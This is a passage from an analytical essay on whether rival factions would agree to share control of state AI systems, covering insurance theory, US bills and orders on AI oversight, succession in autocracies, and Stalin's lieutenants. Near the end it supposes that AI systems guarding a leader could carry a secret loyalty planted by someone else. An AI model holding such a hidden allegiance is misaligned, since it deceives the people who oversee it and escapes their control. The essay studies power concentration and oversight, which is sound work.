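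Even so, the factions should probably accept that account. Armstrong and colleagues find it safest when nobody knows even their own strength, but a general who has tested his drones can't return to that ignorance. Without openness, the factions would realistically have a mixture of private knowledge, leaks and guesses, which leaves room for both overconfidence and fear. The argument for secrecy is strongest late in a close race, when a small lead would decide the outcome. The factions could stop publishing test scores at that point, but they would need to keep the inspectors in the data centres because an undetected breach would then do the most harm.

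## Who is actually uncertain: three kinds of state

In the examples so far, every faction had some chance of winning. In a real state, one of the people who would have to accept the council usually commands the AI systems already and may be sure of keeping them. Forethought's argument assumes that nobody yet knows who will be able to take over. That assumption holds fairly well for an elected government that may lose the next election, only partly for an ageing ruler with no settled successor, and hardly at all for a leader who already controls the army and the AI.

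### An elected government that may lose

President Donald Trump commands the US government's AI systems until January 2029, when the constitution's two-term limit requires him to leave. He can be fairly sure of his position until then, but the rest of his party doesn't know who will command the systems afterwards. Democrats don't know either, but they have reason to limit a president they oppose regardless of who they expect to hold power next. Uncertainty about future power is therefore better tested by whether Republicans accept limits while they hold the presidency, and whether Democrats still want limits when they expect to win it back.

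Insurance theory predicts that a governing party becomes more interested in limits as its term runs out. Suppose limits on government AI do the party 10 units of harm a year while it holds the presidency and 15 units of good a year while a rival does, and ignore everything after the next four-year term. With four years left, the limits would do the party 40 units of harm before the election, then another 40 if it wins or 60 units of good if it loses. The party can expect to gain overall only if its chance of losing is above 80%. That threshold falls to 60% with two years left and to 40% on the eve of the election. If the limits started only with the next president, the threshold would be 40% throughout the current term. A Republican who proposed limits starting in January 2029 would therefore show much more clearly that they wanted insurance than one who proposed limits starting today.

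The table sorts the main American measures by whom they limit.

| Measure | Whom it limits | Stage reached by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Order on neutral AI in government | Federal agencies, until a president withdraws it | In force |
| Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons | The Pentagon, until it rescinds the directive | In force |
| June 2026 order on early access to models | Nobody | Voluntary for developers |
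| Anthropic's contract terms | The Pentagon, as a customer | Rejected by the Pentagon |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Companies setting up controls |
| SAFE AI Act | Companies | Outline only |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies | In committee |
| American AI Security Act | Companies | In committee |
| Senate draft of the annual defence bill | The Pentagon | Not law |
| Government Surveillance Reform Act | Intelligence and police agencies | Introduced in March |

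The executive can undo the rules it has written for itself. One order requires AI systems in government to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and Forethought would like Congress to refine those requirements and put them into law. By contrast, Trump's order of June 2, 2026 tells agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Early access may help the government find dangers, but it also gives the executive access to models that its domestic rivals lack.

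The White House accord of September 29 doesn't limit the government either. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a one-page agreement in which six companies agreed to monitor their models, check their own controls and bring in outside auditors. Trump called this self-policing. By December the companies had promised to hire the auditors before the end of the year, and they wanted an independent oversight committee to meet by January 31, 2027, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), from the Czech news site iDNES.cz. The committee will judge whether companies keep the accord but has no say over what a president does with AI.

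Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force, which looks a little more like the adviser's council because it brings several departments together. The director of national intelligence chairs it, the vice president and the defence secretary are members, and it has 120 days to report to Trump (*Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Hindustan Times). The force can advise the president, but it gives the opposition no share of control. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the initiative lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

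Anthropic, a private company, came closer to limiting the executive. In January 2026 the War Department asked AI developers for unrestricted access to their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why Anthropic is suing the Pentagon*. When Anthropic kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, the department labelled it a supply-chain risk, which effectively shut Claude out of the defence industry. Anthropic sued and won a preliminary injunction, as Just Security notes in *Questions Congress Should Ask Before Renewing Section 702*. But the lawsuit is mainly about the label, so even a final victory would probably not oblige the Pentagon to accept the two bans, and the Pentagon already has other suppliers.

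The dispute drew in members of both parties. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, told Axios that Congress needed to weigh in on a tool that could result in mass surveillance (*Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight*, 2026). Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, objected to the Pentagon demanding "complete obedience" from Anthropic (Axios, *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash*, 2026). Both were talking about what the present Pentagon might do.

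#### Bills that limit companies

Much of the cooperation between the parties has produced bills about AI companies. In November two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require leading developers to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents. Representative Sara Jacobs said that no industry gets to police itself. Her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), also mentions emergency authority to stop dangerous models.

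Two other bills, each with a Democratic and a Republican sponsor, would give the executive new powers. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow down or shut down a powerful system after an incident. A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The American AI Security Act would make developers submit their strongest models to the National Security Agency, usually for 30 days, before releasing them.

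These powers could prevent a disaster, but a president bent on capture could also use an incident as a pretext to shut down a supplier his rivals depended on, or exploit his agencies' early access to a new model. So even if the two parties agree to regulate AI companies, they may not be ready to share control of state AI, and the regulation could strengthen the executive in some respects.

#### Bills that limit the executive

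In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee put the most detailed limits on military AI into its draft of the annual defence bill. The draft would require that operators be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon keep records of how the weapons chose their targets. It would also ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), most of the language came from a bill by two Democrats, Coons and Jack Reed, and the Republican majority accepted it.

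A president's own party agreed to limit his Pentagon a few months before an election it was likely to lose. Insurance theory predicts this, but other explanations fit equally well. The draft would write the Pentagon's existing review process into law and direct the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, so Republicans gave up little. They also had reason to include Democratic ideas because Democrats could block the bill.

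The draft also would not create shared control. It aims to keep human commanders responsible for the use of force, but this would not stop a commander who misuses that force himself. Its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic proposals, although an opposition party might fear surveillance more than any other use of AI.

Senate Democrats then blocked the whole defence bill in July in protest at the war with Iran, according to *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* (War on the Rocks). The party out of power thus held up limits that its own senators had written, because protesting the war mattered more to it at the time. In mid-November the bill's future was still uncertain, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). By then, lawmakers were also proposing safeguards for AI agents in federal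 agencies, as DiMolfetta reported in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (2026).

The fight over surveillance is better evidence that Republicans will limit a Republican president. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad, including messages Americans send them. According to Just Security, a special court approves the general procedures but doesn't decide whom the agencies target. In March 2026, members of both parties introduced the Government Surveillance Reform Act. Under the bill, agencies would need a warrant to read Americans' messages collected this way, except in emergencies, and to buy Americans' personal data from commercial brokers.

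Neither rule mentions state AI, but both would restrict what it could analyse. *The Government Surveillance Reform Act* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) argues that bulk data was of limited use when human analysts had to read each record, but AI can turn millions of records into detailed accounts of people's lives. It recommends the bill as a practical way to limit the concentration of power through AI. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, Republicans and Democrats together voted down several extensions of Section 702 that lacked reforms, and the law expired on June 12. The administration was still pressing Congress to renew it.

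#### The reasons politicians gave

The bill's sponsors didn't explain it as insurance. Two Republican sponsors focused on rights: Senator Mike Lee cited civil liberties in *Lee Introduces Bipartisan Government Surveillance Reform Act* (Office of Sen. Mike Lee, 2026), and Representative Warren Davidson objected to unconstitutional warrantless searches, according to his office's *Davidson Introduces Sweeping FISA Reform Bill* (2026). Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, was worried about the current administration. In his April speech *FISA* (Wyden, 2026), he warned colleagues that they would be responsible when "the Trump team" abused its spying powers. He added that he had asked several leading AI companies whether agencies could use their products to analyse Americans' data from bulk surveillance, and none had denied it.

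Hamadanchy, a witness, came closest to making the argument from uncertainty. In testimony published by Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee, he said that administrations of both parties had abused surveillance powers. If both parties have done so, each has reason to fear the other. But he was describing past abuses, and he isn't a politician deciding which powers to give up.

None of these statements shows a politician asking for limits because the other party may one day command the systems. This is weak evidence against the theory, since few politicians want to announce that they expect to lose. But it means the votes can't count as evidence for the theory, because a senator who cares about the constitution and one who fears the next president would vote the same way on a warrant requirement.

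A politician may also support an AI bill simply to keep her seat. More than half of voters in one exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

Fear of losing his seat can also lead a politician to do nothing. War on the Rocks attributes Republican deference to Trump partly to the fear that he will back their primary opponents. Ginsburg's inequality treats a party as a single actor that weighs its years in office against its years in opposition, but a congressman might lose a primary next spring, and he would then get nothing from a law that protects his party in 2029.

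#### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they have signalled they will examine how federal agencies use AI for surveillance. Forethought had expected a Congress controlled by the other party to have more reason to oversee the executive. That reason comes from present rivalry, so it would exist even if everyone knew who would win in 2028.

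Some of the oversight concerns the president personally. In October two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, sent a letter asking for a briefing on Trump's own use of chatbots, though the letter can't compel an answer. According to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, they cited reports that Trump had talked for hours to Grok, Elon Musk's AI assistant, and asked it how Venezuelans would react to the capture of Nicolás Maduro. If the reports are right, a company's owner could influence a president through a product that no other faction can inspect.

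A law would need Republican help because Congress can override a president's veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each house. If everyone voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The administration has also denied that Congress has the authority to impose some existing limits, and has refused to follow others. War on the Rocks concludes that Congress would then have to rely on its control of money, on hearings and on impeachment. Convicting an impeached president also requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. American politicians can still penalize a president for capture, but the most powerful tools require support from some of his own party.

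### An ageing ruler with no settled successor

In the three-faction state, the generals and the interior minister don't know who will follow the old president. The president doesn't know how long he will live or whether someone will remove him first, but he needn't worry about a long life in opposition. A council would constrain him for the rest of his life and mostly benefit others after his death. He might still want one to protect his family or to retire safely. Otherwise, the theory predicts that his lieutenants will want shared control and he will resist it.

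The president could try to settle the matter by naming an heir, but then officials would start to court the heir, who would gain if the president died early. Political scientists call this the crown-prince problem. Naming an heir also changes what the lieutenants want. In the first invented example of the capture threshold, three equal factions preferred the council because capture was worth attempting only above a 60% chance of winning. If being named heir raises the minister's chance to 70% and leaves the others with 15% each, the minister no longer wants an equal share. The general now badly needs the council, but he may also be tempted to strike before the heir's position is secure.

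A succession *procedure* avoids some of this. Suppose the factions agree that the council will choose the next president by secret ballot within 30 days of a vacancy. Everyone then knows how the council will choose, but not who will win.

There is some evidence that succession rules keep the peace. Frantz and Stein found in *Countering Coups* (2017) that coup attempts were less likely in dictatorships with institutionalised succession rules than in those without. They argue that such rules give members of the elite less reason to grab power pre-emptively, because someone who expects an orderly transfer can wait for it. Meng's *Winning the Game of Thrones* (2021), a study of written constitutions in sub-Saharan Africa from 1960 to 2010, found that power was more likely to change hands peacefully where the constitution laid down a succession procedure.

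Both findings are correlations, and an already stable regime may find it easier to write and follow such rules. The findings also concern coups and handovers, so they don't show that anyone shared command of weapons.

A bigger problem for Forethought's argument is that succession rules may work by making the future less uncertain. Many constitutions specify which office-holder takes over, so everyone knows who is next. The generals may be willing to share control if they don't know who will win, but they may attack if they don't know whether they will survive the succession. A council helps if it removes their doubt about surviving but leaves them unsure who will win.

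The president may prefer to leave both as they are. Suppose each lieutenant's position is worth 20 while the president lives, and a free-for-all after his death would be worth −10 to each, as in the earlier example. They would then all want him to stay alive. But if a council guaranteed each of them 30 after his death, they would be better off without him and would have a reason to hasten his death. Frantz and Stein's result suggests that this fear is exaggerated, or else that rulers adopt rules mainly where it is safe to do so.

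A ruler could compromise by having the state's AI systems obey him for life and the council from the moment he dies or becomes unable to rule. He would give up almost nothing while he was healthy. But somebody would have to tell the systems that he was no longer fit, and whoever could do that could depose him. If he kept a veto over the declaration, he could go on commanding the drones long after he had stopped making sense. He could also rewrite the arrangement when his judgment was poor, unless the other factions already held keys needed to update the systems.

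Rival elites can share power and still fear each other, as Joseph Stalin's lieutenants did when they took over collectively after his death in March 1953, with no agreed heir. By the end of June, the others had enlisted army officers to arrest Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the interior ministry and its police. They seem to have trusted collective rule only once the man with the most dangerous forces was gone. Their plot depended on officers who were willing to act against the police chief, and an interior minister whose AI patrol systems obeyed only him would be much harder to arrest.

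### A leader who already controls the army and the AI

Once one leader has captured state AI and the army, very little doubt remains, for him or anyone else, that he will stay in power. The losers would accept almost any terms for a council to share control, but he has no reason to agree to one.

The capture threshold shows what could change his mind. If he is certain to win, sole control is worth 100 minus the losses he takes to keep it, and a share is worth 30. He will share only if others can raise those losses above 70 or make sole control less valuable. For example, if the company that repairs the drones stopped work and the value of sole control fell from 100 to 25, he would do better with a share, provided that sharing brought the company back.

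Somebody else must have leverage, as with a dictator whose allies can remove him, but suppliers or foreign governments won't necessarily use theirs to help the other factions. A supplier that could stop the drones might ask for a long contract or a seat for its chief executive, rather than the minister's release from prison.

The leader may be less secure than he thinks. The AI systems that guard him could contain a secret loyalty to someone else, and the stronger the systems are, the more dangerous that loyalty would be. He might therefore let several rival teams inspect them, since a team that had planted a loyalty couldn't count on the others to miss it. The teams would have access to the systems but no command over them. Their engineers would still learn how the systems work, which could later make them harder to replace and better able to resist him.

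The leader might also keep a council for show, as Stalin did with the Politburo. A better sign of shared control would be a case where the leader gave an order that broke the rules, the AI systems refused it, and he didn't alter them afterward.

### What would count against the theory

The people who most want shared control are usually the ones who don't have the systems. In the United States they are the opposition, and in the old president's state they are his lieutenants. So a call for limits from somebody in a country proves little. The theory has to be judged by how those who would have to give something up behave, and whether that changes when their chance of losing power changes.

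The period up to the November 2028 election is a fair test of the theory in the United States. If Republicans come to expect defeat, the theory predicts that more of them will support laws that bind the executive's use of AI, especially laws that take effect with the next president. Flat or falling support would count against the theory. It would count more strongly against it if the administration responded to bad polls by loosening the limits on its own systems, as Popova's idea of strategic pressure predicts.

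Democrats provide a test in the other direction. If they become favourites for the presidency, under insurance theory they should lose interest in binding it, as Italy's Christian Democrats lost interest in their constitutional court. If they instead pass limits that their own president will have to obey, conviction or pressure from voters would explain it better than insurance. Laws that bind only companies are not evidence for or against the theory.

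The theory would be in doubt if an ageing ruler's lieutenants repeatedly refused any rules for state AI, even though they had similar prospects, much to lose and a safe way to talk to one another. A single refusal could be the result of mistrust. Stronger evidence against the theory would be that states with a clear heir shared control of their armed systems more readily than states with an open succession, because uncertainty would then be making shared control less likely. A healthy ruler who let a council overrule him without pressure from anyone would also be hard to explain.

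A leader who already has complete power would be evidence against the theory if he accepted real limits when nobody could hurt him for refusing, and kept to them after they had stopped him from getting something he wanted. But someone defending the theory could nearly always find a threat afterwards, such as a nervous lender or a restless city. To test the theory properly, researchers would have to list in advance who could hurt the leader and how badly, and then see whether he shared control when nobody was on the list.
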